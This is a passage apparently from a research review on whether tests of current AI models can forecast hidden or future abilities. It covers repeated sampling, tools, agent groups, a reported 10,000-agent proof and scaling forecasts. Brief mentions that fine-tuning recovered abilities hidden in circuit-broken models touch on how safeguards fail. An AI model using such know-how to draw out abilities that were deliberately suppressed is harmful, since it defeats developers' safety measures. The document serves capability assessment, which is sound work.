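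Cai and colleagues combined the two methods in a curriculum. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model up to 256 times per problem to sort the problems by difficulty. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems: 10 that the model solved only after many attempts and 10 slightly too hard for it. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to a suitable range of problems. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

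The original models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing all 256.

The original models may also have been more capable than these tests showed. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for its base version on the same benchmark. Given this gap, the curriculum could have worked partly by helping the models finish their answers or present them properly. At 256 attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher did slightly better than the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three benchmarks.

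Twenty worked solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics from scratch, but they could introduce a method that the model then practises on its own. As with the unlearned facts, an assessor could check whether this happened by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few such solutions and testing it on problems that need different methods. Improvement on those problems would suggest that the solutions brought out an ability the model already had.

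### What a base model's pass@k predicts

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that sampling a base model will help predict the results of later training. Coverage is the probability a pretrained model gives to good answers. The paper argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of both further training and methods that pick the best of many samples. It also finds that average pretraining loss can be a poor guide to later performance.

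Two models with the same average loss can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose one gives the right answer a probability of 1% on every problem, while the other gives it 50% on half of the problems and 0.02% on the rest. The average log probability is the same for both. With 500 attempts per problem, the first model would solve 99% of the problems and the second only 55%. Reinforcement learning would therefore have correct answers to reward on almost every problem with the first model, but would rarely have any on half of the problems with the second.

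Qu reports that Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that models with high scores after fine-tuning on examples sometimes had worse results after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out examples were much better predictors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues' figures suggest a rough rule for ordinary training, that a trained model's pass@1 is close to its base model's pass@4. The two scores were 19.8% and 20.8% for their smaller model, and 28.3% and 27.3% for the larger. Two models trained by the same recipe are not enough to establish a general rule.

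Low pass@k is harder to interpret. Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it does each step on its own. If it does well on both, training should mostly make it more reliable. If it does well only on the steps, the obstacle is combining them. If it does badly on both, it probably needs training on new material first. A model that solves whole problems but fails the supposed steps may be using another method or remembering the answers.

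Qu tested part of this scheme on three small models with artificial tasks. Some versions could do every step reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not help them. Reinforcement learning did produce large gains after a modest amount of supervised practice in combining steps, which made complete solutions possible. Pass@k would have been near zero for the first versions, a correct sign that reinforcement learning alone would fail, but it would not have shown how little supervised practice they needed.

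Testing too few problems can also make training seem less promising than it is. Suppose a model solves each problem of a certain kind once in 10,000 attempts. An assessor who tries 50 of them 128 times each has a 53% chance of seeing no successes. A developer who trains on 10,000 such problems, with eight attempts at each, can expect about eight successes in the first pass. Training on those successes may raise the success rate on all the other problems, since the same weights produce every answer. The assessor should therefore compare the total number of test attempts with the number the developer will make in training.

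Pass@k also cannot predict the effect of training on a teacher's solutions that do not yet exist, or of changing the training method. After further training, a model may fail at something its base model can still do occasionally. If a developer releases both, testing only the further-trained version could miss an ability that users can draw out of the base version.

### How far the results carry to frontier models

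Most of these experiments used models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all used mathematics, programming or puzzles. Models of any size need an occasional success, because even a frontier model learns nothing from the rewards in a group where every attempt fails.

The proportions are less likely to carry over to frontier models. Larger base models are likely enough to produce more of the solutions that reinforcement learning should have more to bring out. But frontier developers can also run far more attempts, so training can find and reinforce rarer successes. In Wu and colleagues' counts, the two 14-billion-parameter models gained 8 and 16 problems and lost 23 each, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL gained 48 and lost 175. These models came from different developers and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

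Many developers add mid-training, a period of further next-token training on selected material, before reinforcement learning begins. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, splitting a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points on the hardest problems. A company that compares only its base model with its finished product cannot tell how much of the improvement came from new material and how much from practice during reinforcement learning. To find out, it would need to save the model after each stage and sample each version's answers to the same problems. Outside researchers can rarely do this for the leading closed models, because they usually have access only to the finished product.

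## Tools, outside information and groups of agents

A developer can give a model a program to run, documents to read or thousands of copies of itself to work with, all without changing its weights through further training. If the model then succeeds, part of the success comes from the addition, and a test of the model alone could not have shown that part.

### The theorem about tools

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) set out to prove that tools enlarge the range of solutions a model can produce. They compare a language model that writes only text with the same model when it can also call an outside program, whose output is added to the text before the model continues. Like Wu and colleagues, they count a solution as within reach if its probability is at least some threshold ε.

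The proof has two parts. Whatever the text-only model can write, the model with the tool can also write, simply by never calling the tool. To show that the tool adds something, Lin and Xu imagine a black box H that returns a random string of m bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input comes up again. Suppose the solution to a problem has to contain H(x). A model that can call H gets the string at once. A text-only model has to guess it, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. For a complete solution y*, this gives

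probability of y* without the tool = probability of y* with the tool × 2^−m.

If m is 256, the last factor is about 10^−77. A model that solves the problem half the time with the tool would practically never solve it without the tool, so any sensible threshold falls between the two success rates.

The first part of the proof shows only that text solutions keep a nonzero probability when the model gets a tool. That probability can still fall below ε. For example, a model might call the tool so often that it produces a text solution 0.1% of the time, down from 10% without the tool.

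The black box is also an idealisation. Lin and Xu use it to stand in for real functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a fixed series of simple operations on bits. A text-only model could in principle write out every operation instead of guessing. Whether such a model can do without a real tool therefore depends largely on how long the written-out version would be.

### Short programs and long texts

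Lin and Xu's second argument is that a tool lets a model solve problems that would take too much text to work through in writing. They set a budget of B tokens for the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. B might be the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. A program that checks every number from 1 to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens. If the model wrote out each check instead, at ten tokens per check, it would need 100 million. For any budget, some problem is large enough that the written-out search exceeds the budget while the program still fits.

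The comparison assumes that both versions follow the same method, but a model without a tool might find a shortcut. For example, it could add up the numbers from 1 to 10 million with a short formula instead of one at a time. Token counts also leave out running time. A program that tries all 2^256 possible keys is very short but would never finish.

### Mathematics with and without Python

To test the theory, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text alone, on two years of AIME and on 512 very hard problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

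| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, Python | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2025, Python | AIME 2025, text | Omni-MATH, Python | Omni-MATH, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 63% | 68% | 52% | 51% | 36% |
| 16 | 90% | 83% | 91% | 76% | 72% | 56% |
| 256 | 97% | 90% | 97% | 87% | 82% | 68% |

The text-only model never caught up with the model that had Python, unlike the base models that overtook their trained versions in earlier experiments. Of the 512 Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python solved about 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model had failed 256 times. It failed about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model had solved, so the tool did not simply add to the problems the model could already solve. On each AIME, the model with Python led by only two or three problems at 256 attempts.

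These figures combine the effects of Python and the training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version but did not use it in this comparison. Reinforcement learning on text usually adds little at 256 attempts, so Python probably accounts for most of the lead there, though perhaps not at one attempt.

Python helped even on problems that seem to have little to do with computing. Another model rated each Omni-MATH problem by how far a standard algorithm would solve it, and on the least algorithmic ones, having Python still gave a lead of about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts. One problem was to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. The model derived an equation from the geometry, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. It had the mathematical insight in its weights, but would have scored nothing for it in a test without Python.

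### What the tool does and what the model does

In the theorem's formula, the factor 2^−m reflects the tool's contribution, which is computing the hash. The other factor, the probability of y* with the tool, depends on whether the model identifies that H(x) is needed, writes the call correctly and uses the result properly. Only this skill in using the tool can be latent in the model. An assessor could measure it without a working tool by pausing the model when it writes the call, pasting in the correct string and letting it continue.

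Models do not always use a tool they have. On one hard AIME problem, Lin and Xu's model did not call Python in 4 of its 16 attempts. After Lin and Xu changed the training to favour earlier calls, it used Python in all 16. Across AIME 2025, the model's rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy hardly changed. The number of calls would therefore be a poor measure of how well a model uses a tool.

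What an assessor can learn in advance depends on the tool:

- **The tool exists and the assessor can include it.** Python interpreters, search engines and programs that scan for software flaws belong here. The assessor can run the test with the tool, so a later success with it need not come as a surprise. The difficulty is thinking of the right tools and combinations of tools.
- **The assessor can imitate the tool.** A tester may have no access to a laboratory instrument or a company's private records, but may know what they would return. The tester can then answer the model's requests by hand. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they put the missing biology in the prompt and found that their filtered models could use it.
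- **The tool or fact does not exist yet.** Nobody can supply the details of a software flaw that nobody has discovered, or the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved.

Imitation works well only when the tester can answer whatever the model asks. If the model designs a new experiment, the tester may not know what the result would be. Supplying a result that the model didn't ask for is easier, but it doesn't test whether the model would have known to ask for it.

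The only successes that present measurements cannot detect at all are those that depend on a missing tool or fact. Lin and Xu's informal extension of their theorem to search engines explains why. If a document contains 100 bits that the model cannot infer from what it knows, the model would need about 2^100 guesses to reproduce them. An assessor without the document would face the same problem. Testing the model on similar documents would still be useful, but it would not show what this one would make possible. A tool can also change category as soon as somebody publishes it.

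### How much scaffolds add

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that some enhancements were worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. The estimate covered tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. The researchers used published gains, without running experiments, to calculate how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. More recent experiments test whether the plain model would have done as well with the same number of calls as the enhanced one.

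*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that independent attempts solved more competitive programming problems for the same money than SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model edits and reruns its code. The scaffold often spent its budget on unproductive revisions. The comparison covers only one scaffold, and the paper makes an exception for interactive work such as software engineering.

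In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model fixed and searched automatically for better prompts. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the new prompt raised success from about 66% to 75%. They then added a planner and a critic, both using the same model. Success was 77%, but the difference from 75% was well within the margin of error, and each task took 1.8 times as many model calls. On a simulated shopping site, neither change helped.

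On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model needed that reasoning, and the standard scaffold had been discarding it. Dylan and colleagues' planner and critic gave their model nothing it lacked, and the critic never changed the chosen action. An assessor looking for large hidden gains should probably start with what the model lacks in the test set-up, such as memory or the chance to try an action and see the result.

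### Groups compared with independent attempts

An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps. Several agents can work as a group by sending each other messages. A group of five makes at least five times as many model calls as one agent, so outperforming a single attempt proves little. It is fairer to compare the group with independent attempts that use the same total amount of computing.

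In *PACE* (2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies on this basis. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, had five copies of a model answer each question and then debate it. The debate scored 71.5%, compared with an average of 67.0% for a single copy. But a majority vote on the answers the five copies gave before they exchanged any messages scored 74.7%, so the messages made the result worse.

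Across the nine studies, groups of agents scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than independent samples or a single agent with matched resources, and did no better in 74% of comparisons. Six of the studies were sceptical audits, so these figures may be less favourable to groups than those from a random sample of the literature.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from such debates. If Y is the right answer, X the information that every agent starts with, and H the record of all their messages, then

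I(Y; H | X) = 0.

Each message depends only on X and some randomness, so it can't contain any information about Y that isn't already in X. Messages might still help, because a model that reads the same facts again may reason about them better. Further independent attempts would also help, and the formula doesn't show which helps more.

Agents can also talk each other out of correct answers. Suppose that in each round of debate, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards 20/(20 + 10), or 67%, whatever its starting value. Debate therefore helps a model that starts at 50% accuracy but harms one that starts at 80%.

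Tran and Kiela (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several facts in sequence. With the same number of thinking tokens, a single agent matched or beat every type of group at all but the smallest budget. They argue that when one agent summarises a text for another, information can be lost but not gained. Their argument allows for an exception when a single agent copes badly with a long or cluttered text, because a group that divides and filters the material may then recover more of the information.

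### When messages help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets. Relative to a single agent, group performance ranged from 81% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Once a single agent scored above about 45%, adding agents tended to lower performance.

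That threshold makes single-agent tests somewhat useful for forecasting. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, it correctly predicted the effect of using a group in 94% of the validation configurations, which covered software engineering and command-line tasks. It is less useful for tasks on which a single agent scores zero, because it indicates that a group could help but not by how much. Even Kim and colleagues' fuller statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

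Some groups of agents that exchange messages beat independent attempts by a wide margin. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports that it took about 13 independent agents to match a communicating team of three, and about 33 to match a team of five. In two of the games tested, a team of five also did better after the first level than one agent with five times as many actions.

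The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that agents in a game learn things by acting. One agent may discover what a button does and tell the others, whose shared instructions did not include that fact. The equation above then no longer applies, because it assumes that no information comes in from outside. A proof checker or a program's test suite can also supply new facts. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. When its agents shared their progress on parts of the proof, putting all the computing into one group worked better than splitting it between two separate copies, up to about 1,200 model calls. When the agents worked in sequence, this held up to about 22 calls.

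Agents given different information do not always combine it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested five copies of a small Llama model on puzzles in which the evidence given to every copy pointed to a wrong answer, and the evidence divided among them pointed to the right one. One copy with all the evidence scored 93%. The five copies scored 18% after debating, below the 25% expected from guessing, and every copy passed on all the evidence that it alone held in only 6% of puzzles. Testing a single copy with all the evidence would have greatly overestimated how well the group performed.

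### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Could tests of a single agent have indicated that a group could do this?

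An assessor who tested a small number of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem beforehand would almost certainly not have seen any of them solve it. OpenAI reports that its agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, or 13 million per agent if all 10,000 worked on it throughout. Suppose that an agent working alone with 13 million tokens had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding the proof. Then 10,000 independent agents would have had a 63% chance of finding it at least once, but an assessor who ran 100 would have had a 99% chance of seeing only failures.

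The assessor also could not have given one agent the whole budget, because at 100 tokens a second it would have needed about 41 years to use it. Groups can be worth using just because they are faster. In a robot-routing experiment, *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) found that a rule for coordinating agents cut a team's search time by about 30%, though it acknowledges that a team uses more resources in total than one agent would.

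Cost was less of an obstacle. Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

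Indirect signs were available, but only inside OpenAI. The agents ran on a model that was not available to the public, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, and its benchmark scores, including those in mathematics, were already far higher than earlier models'. OpenAI tried the Millennium problems partly because of those scores and partly because of a rumour that somebody had solved two of them.

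The best warning of the Navier–Stokes proof came from a smaller group of agents on a related problem. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that these equations can also break down. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of its remaining targets and moved agents to it. The warning was very short, because the Euler result came at most about 38 hours before the Navier–Stokes proof.

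OpenAI also gave the Euler result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes as a starting point. That result did not exist when the effort began, so no earlier test could have included it. During the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model, so even a perfect measurement of the first version would not have covered everything that produced the proof.

Researchers also contributed by assigning different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between them. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the unpublished work of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians studying related questions. It thinks de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

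The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, roughly one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Nobody can say how much the messages mattered, because there was no run without them for comparison. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in groups, notes that OpenAI did not attempt a single-agent run. A run of 10,000 agents that could not communicate would have been more informative than a single-agent run, but it would have cost millions of dollars more.

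Smaller groups are affordable to test, and a trend across several sizes could show what a larger group might do. *Avalon-M1* cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 24-hour tasks, with teams of 1 to 100 agents. Scores rose with team size, but the gains shrank with each increase. Extrapolating from 100 agents to 10,000 is a big jump, and group performance does not always change smoothly. In a test of cooperation, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that increasing a group of GPT-5-mini agents from 10 to 20 cut its efficiency from 95% to 30%.

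## Forecasting abilities of the next base model

Sudden successes that come from a new base model are the hardest to anticipate, because assessors have no weights to test until the developer has trained it. They have to forecast from smaller or older models.

Developers can forecast one property of the next base model very well, its pretraining loss. This is the model's average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text, and it falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Researchers measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Marin, a team that develops open language models, trained a series of models called Delphi with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs. Before the largest run, it registered a forecast of the final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result, according to Marin's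 *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the smaller models. For a later model with 129 billion parameters, the team forecast a loss of 2.252, and Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the finished model's loss was lower.

An assessor cannot tell from a loss of 2.252 whether the model can write a working program. Below about 10^21 FLOPs, the Delphi models' benchmark accuracy stayed near chance, even as the probabilities they gave to right answers improved smoothly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of the formulas for extrapolating benchmark scores to larger models proved reliable.

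Human forecasters have a mixed record too. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley. In 2021, the forecasters badly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The forecasts they made a year later, for 2023, were much closer.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and said that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the addition example. The science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that this reply had "debunked" the earlier paper.

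That was too strong. The 2022 paper had itself warned that strict scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump. Researchers also devised the smoother measures only after seeing the jumps, so, as CSET points out, it remained unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict a jump.

Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by the probability they gave to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat and then rose. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), Schaeffer and colleagues' own figures left jumps unexplained in 8% of the most jump-prone tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

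Some researchers doubt the claims for other reasons. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that nobody has conclusively verified that the abilities in question are new, general and free of memorised answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that scoring partly explains many jumps, but that others are real transitions. It lists forecasting the threshold from small models as an open problem.

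Even where a smooth measure exists, a forecaster has to convert it into a success rate. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 40% and one wrong option 35%, while a larger model gives them 45% and 50%. The larger model's top answer is wrong, even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. Marin converts the measure using a curve fitted to other developers' models. This is sensible for established benchmarks, but it cannot help with an ability that no existing model has shown.

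### Moving the jump to a smaller model

Snell and colleagues found another way to get a signal from models that score at chance. When they fine-tuned models on a task, performance began to rise at an earlier, weaker stage of pretraining than it did with ordinary prompting, and more fine-tuning data moved the starting point further back. Their method uses this pattern:

1. Take versions of a model saved at many points in pretraining, and record the pretraining loss of each.
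2. Fine-tune copies of each version on different amounts of data for the task, and test them.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise.
4. Extend the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They describe performance with a line that is flat and then straight. If L is the pretraining loss and E the loss at the bend, or elbow,

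performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

A model with a loss above E scores B, roughly what it would get by guessing. Below E, its score rises in proportion to how far the loss has fallen. The elbow depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

They fit all the constants together. As a simple example, suppose α is 1 and the elbow is at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the elbow by 0.1, so with five examples in a prompt it should be at about 1.87. The developer can then use the loss curve to work out how much compute a model needs to reach that loss.

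Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formulas to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which all scored near chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against the models with 7 and 13 billion. They measured errors in nats, a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits, and counted an error below 0.1 nats as a success. They then removed the later versions of the small model to see how early the forecast still worked:

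| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast error | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.04 nats | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.02 nats | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.06 nats | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats could correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further test, Snell and colleagues forecast when Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They placed the elbow 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If 0.15 nats corresponds to a model almost five times as large, an error of 0.1 could mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of two or more. They had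 no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this forecast against.

The results also depended on the fine-tuning data. With only one random sample of each amount of data, the error on CommonsenseQA was 0.04 nats for one set of samples and 1.56 for another, and an assessor would not know which set gave the more accurate forecast. The forecasts extended only to models trained with four times the compute, so they would not cover a successor trained with ten times as much. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast some abilities across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but only abilities that its smaller models already showed.

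Each forecast also applies to only one set of training data. OpenLLaMA's second version differs from the first only in its training data, and it reached the MMLU elbow earlier. The method correctly predicted that order from small models trained on each dataset. A developer who changes the data between generations would therefore need to train small models on the new mixture before forecasting.

### Whether fine-tuning uncovers the ability or speeds it up

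Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It might bring out an ability the small model already has, or produce early a change that more pretraining would have made later. In the first case, the ability is already latent in the small model under a budget that includes some fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights and a few hundred examples may be able to use it now, so a forecast that it will appear in the next model overstates how much time is left. In the second case, the small model lacks the ability, and fine-tuning adds an early version of what its successor would learn in pretraining.

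Their experiments give mixed evidence. LoRA moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at rank 1, its smallest size. An update that small has limited room for new knowledge, so this favours the first explanation. But a rank-1 update to a single 3,000-by-3,000 matrix still has 6,000 trainable numbers, far more than the 13 that improved Qwen's mathematics. Adding examples to the prompt hardly moved the elbow, although they tried only zero and five examples. That counts slightly against a latent ability, but in the circuit-broken models, fine-tuning recovered a hidden ability when solved examples in a prompt did not.

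The results suggest that pretraining may supply some of what the task requires and fine-tuning the rest, in shares that change as pretraining goes on. If fine-tuning taught the whole task, it should also have worked on the weakest versions of the model, but those stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K even with all the data. Weaker versions also needed more data. The amount should have mattered little, once there was enough, if fine-tuning only removed a barrier such as a password lock. An assessor could test this explanation by measuring excess description length at each stage of pretraining.

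*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares saved versions of Pythia models from just before and just after a skill appeared, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Forcing up to 16 attention heads in the earlier version to attend to the same tokens as in the later one recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version had nearly everything it needed, but the skill was still absent by the definition used here, because the missing attention patterns came from a model that did not yet exist.

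### Forecasting from hints

When smaller models already score above chance, simpler methods can do well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* uses a two-parameter formula to describe accuracy in models of up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a trained neural network to extend accuracy curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

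For models that score near zero, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the task easier by a controlled amount. They show the model part of a worked solution, hide a share of the solution's words, or mix its next-token scores with those of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Then they fit one formula to all the results. Leaving out its upper and lower limits, it is

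accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c)),

where C is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are constants. If a is 2 and b is 10, raising H by 0.2 improves accuracy as much as ten times the compute. Small models with plenty of help can therefore stand in for large models with none, and setting H to zero gives the forecast.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within 3 percentage points by testing smaller models with hints. These models were trained with at most a thousandth of the compute and scored 2% or lower without hints. The usual method, which uses no hints, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

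This is much further ahead than Snell and colleagues forecast, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is for predicting a score at a known size and the other is for predicting where a rise begins. The large models also already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts, and only Delphi was a series built to one recipe. The method needs a correct solution to reveal, so it could not have forecast success on a theorem that nobody had proved. For long tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this.

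### Progress before the test score moves

Once the new model's training has begun, an assessor inside the company can examine the partly trained weights. Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later start to succeed on new ones. This is called delayed generalisation, or grokking. Internal measures can change while the test score is still flat. The same happened in image generators that could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts could get them to do it.

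Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether such signs give useful warning. In 466 runs with delayed generalisation, a forecaster that combined several signs gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new runs, or 60% of the delay. When Howe changed the training method in ways that altered the usual growth of the weights, the forecaster gave no useful warning, because it had relied on that growth to avoid false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned still worked. This difference matters for a new base model because developers often change training methods between generations.

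Howe also trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting points. Each learned induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that has appeared before, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first. It gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. Training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the models would learn induction, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

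The warning sign failed in a language where looking at the previous token was useful even without induction. Howe used this language to train ten models that could not learn induction, and the previous-token head formed in all ten, so every alarm was false. An assessor who had watched only successful runs would not have found this problem. Requiring an early behavioural sign as well removed the false alarms.

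*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) used an internal sign to predict when a skill would appear in six held-out models, with a median error of 5%. This was a fairly easy test, because five of the six were versions of the models used for fitting, trained on deduplicated data. Howe found that all five Pythia models he examined learned induction after about the same number of tokens, so predicting the same token count for every model might have worked nearly as well.

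These methods rely on measurements from a single training run, so they cannot predict anything before it starts. In a four-month run, a warning that came 15% of the run ahead would give about 18 days, enough to prepare further tests or pause. The methods also require knowing which internal part of the model develops before the ability. Researchers know this for induction, but nobody has identified an equivalent for planning an attack.

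### Runs that differ only by chance

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size on addition, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing one, and the successful share rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model per size could still see a sudden jump between a size where the run happened to fail and the next size, where it happened to succeed.

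This partly supports both sides of the emergence dispute. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure based on loss, so strict scoring had not created the groups. But the ability did not appear at a single model size, and a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed.

They found similar groups in a larger model. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last attention layer and output layer in copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and others at or above chance. The copies in the lower group had not learned the answer format, so their scores may understate their knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached the higher group.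 General training loss formed one smooth cluster throughout, so it could not be used to identify the copies that had failed.

One small model is therefore weak evidence about other models of its size. If 10% of runs at a given size would succeed, a single run has a 90% chance of failing, but twenty runs have an 88% chance of including at least one success. Small runs are cheap enough to repeat, and repeating them improves forecasts. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed for each Delphi size, their average error was 10.2 points, compared with 3.3 when they averaged over several seeds. Snell and colleagues fitted their formulas to versions of one small model from a single run, so some of their forecasts' accuracy could be luck.

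Training more small models cannot remove the uncertainty about the next large one. Suppose that 80% of training runs at the new size would score 90% on a task and the rest would score zero. The average score would be 72%, which no run would get. A more useful forecast would give the 80% chance of success and the 90% score that a successful run would get. Developers normally train a frontier model only once, so even with a perfect forecast, they would have a 20% chance of getting a model that scores zero.

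## Designing assessments around the routes to success

No single test covers every way in which a model might go from failure to success. Repeated sampling cannot show what a model would do with a new tool, and no experiment on today's weights can measure a successor. An assessor can start instead from the person or group whose success would matter, work out which routes are open to them, and test each of those routes separately:

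1. Name the actor and the routes. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can use more attempts, better prompts and outside tools. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and a developer can train a new one.
2. Fix the budget and publish it with the result. It should cover the number and length of attempts, the time spent on prompts, the training examples, the tools and the means of checking answers.
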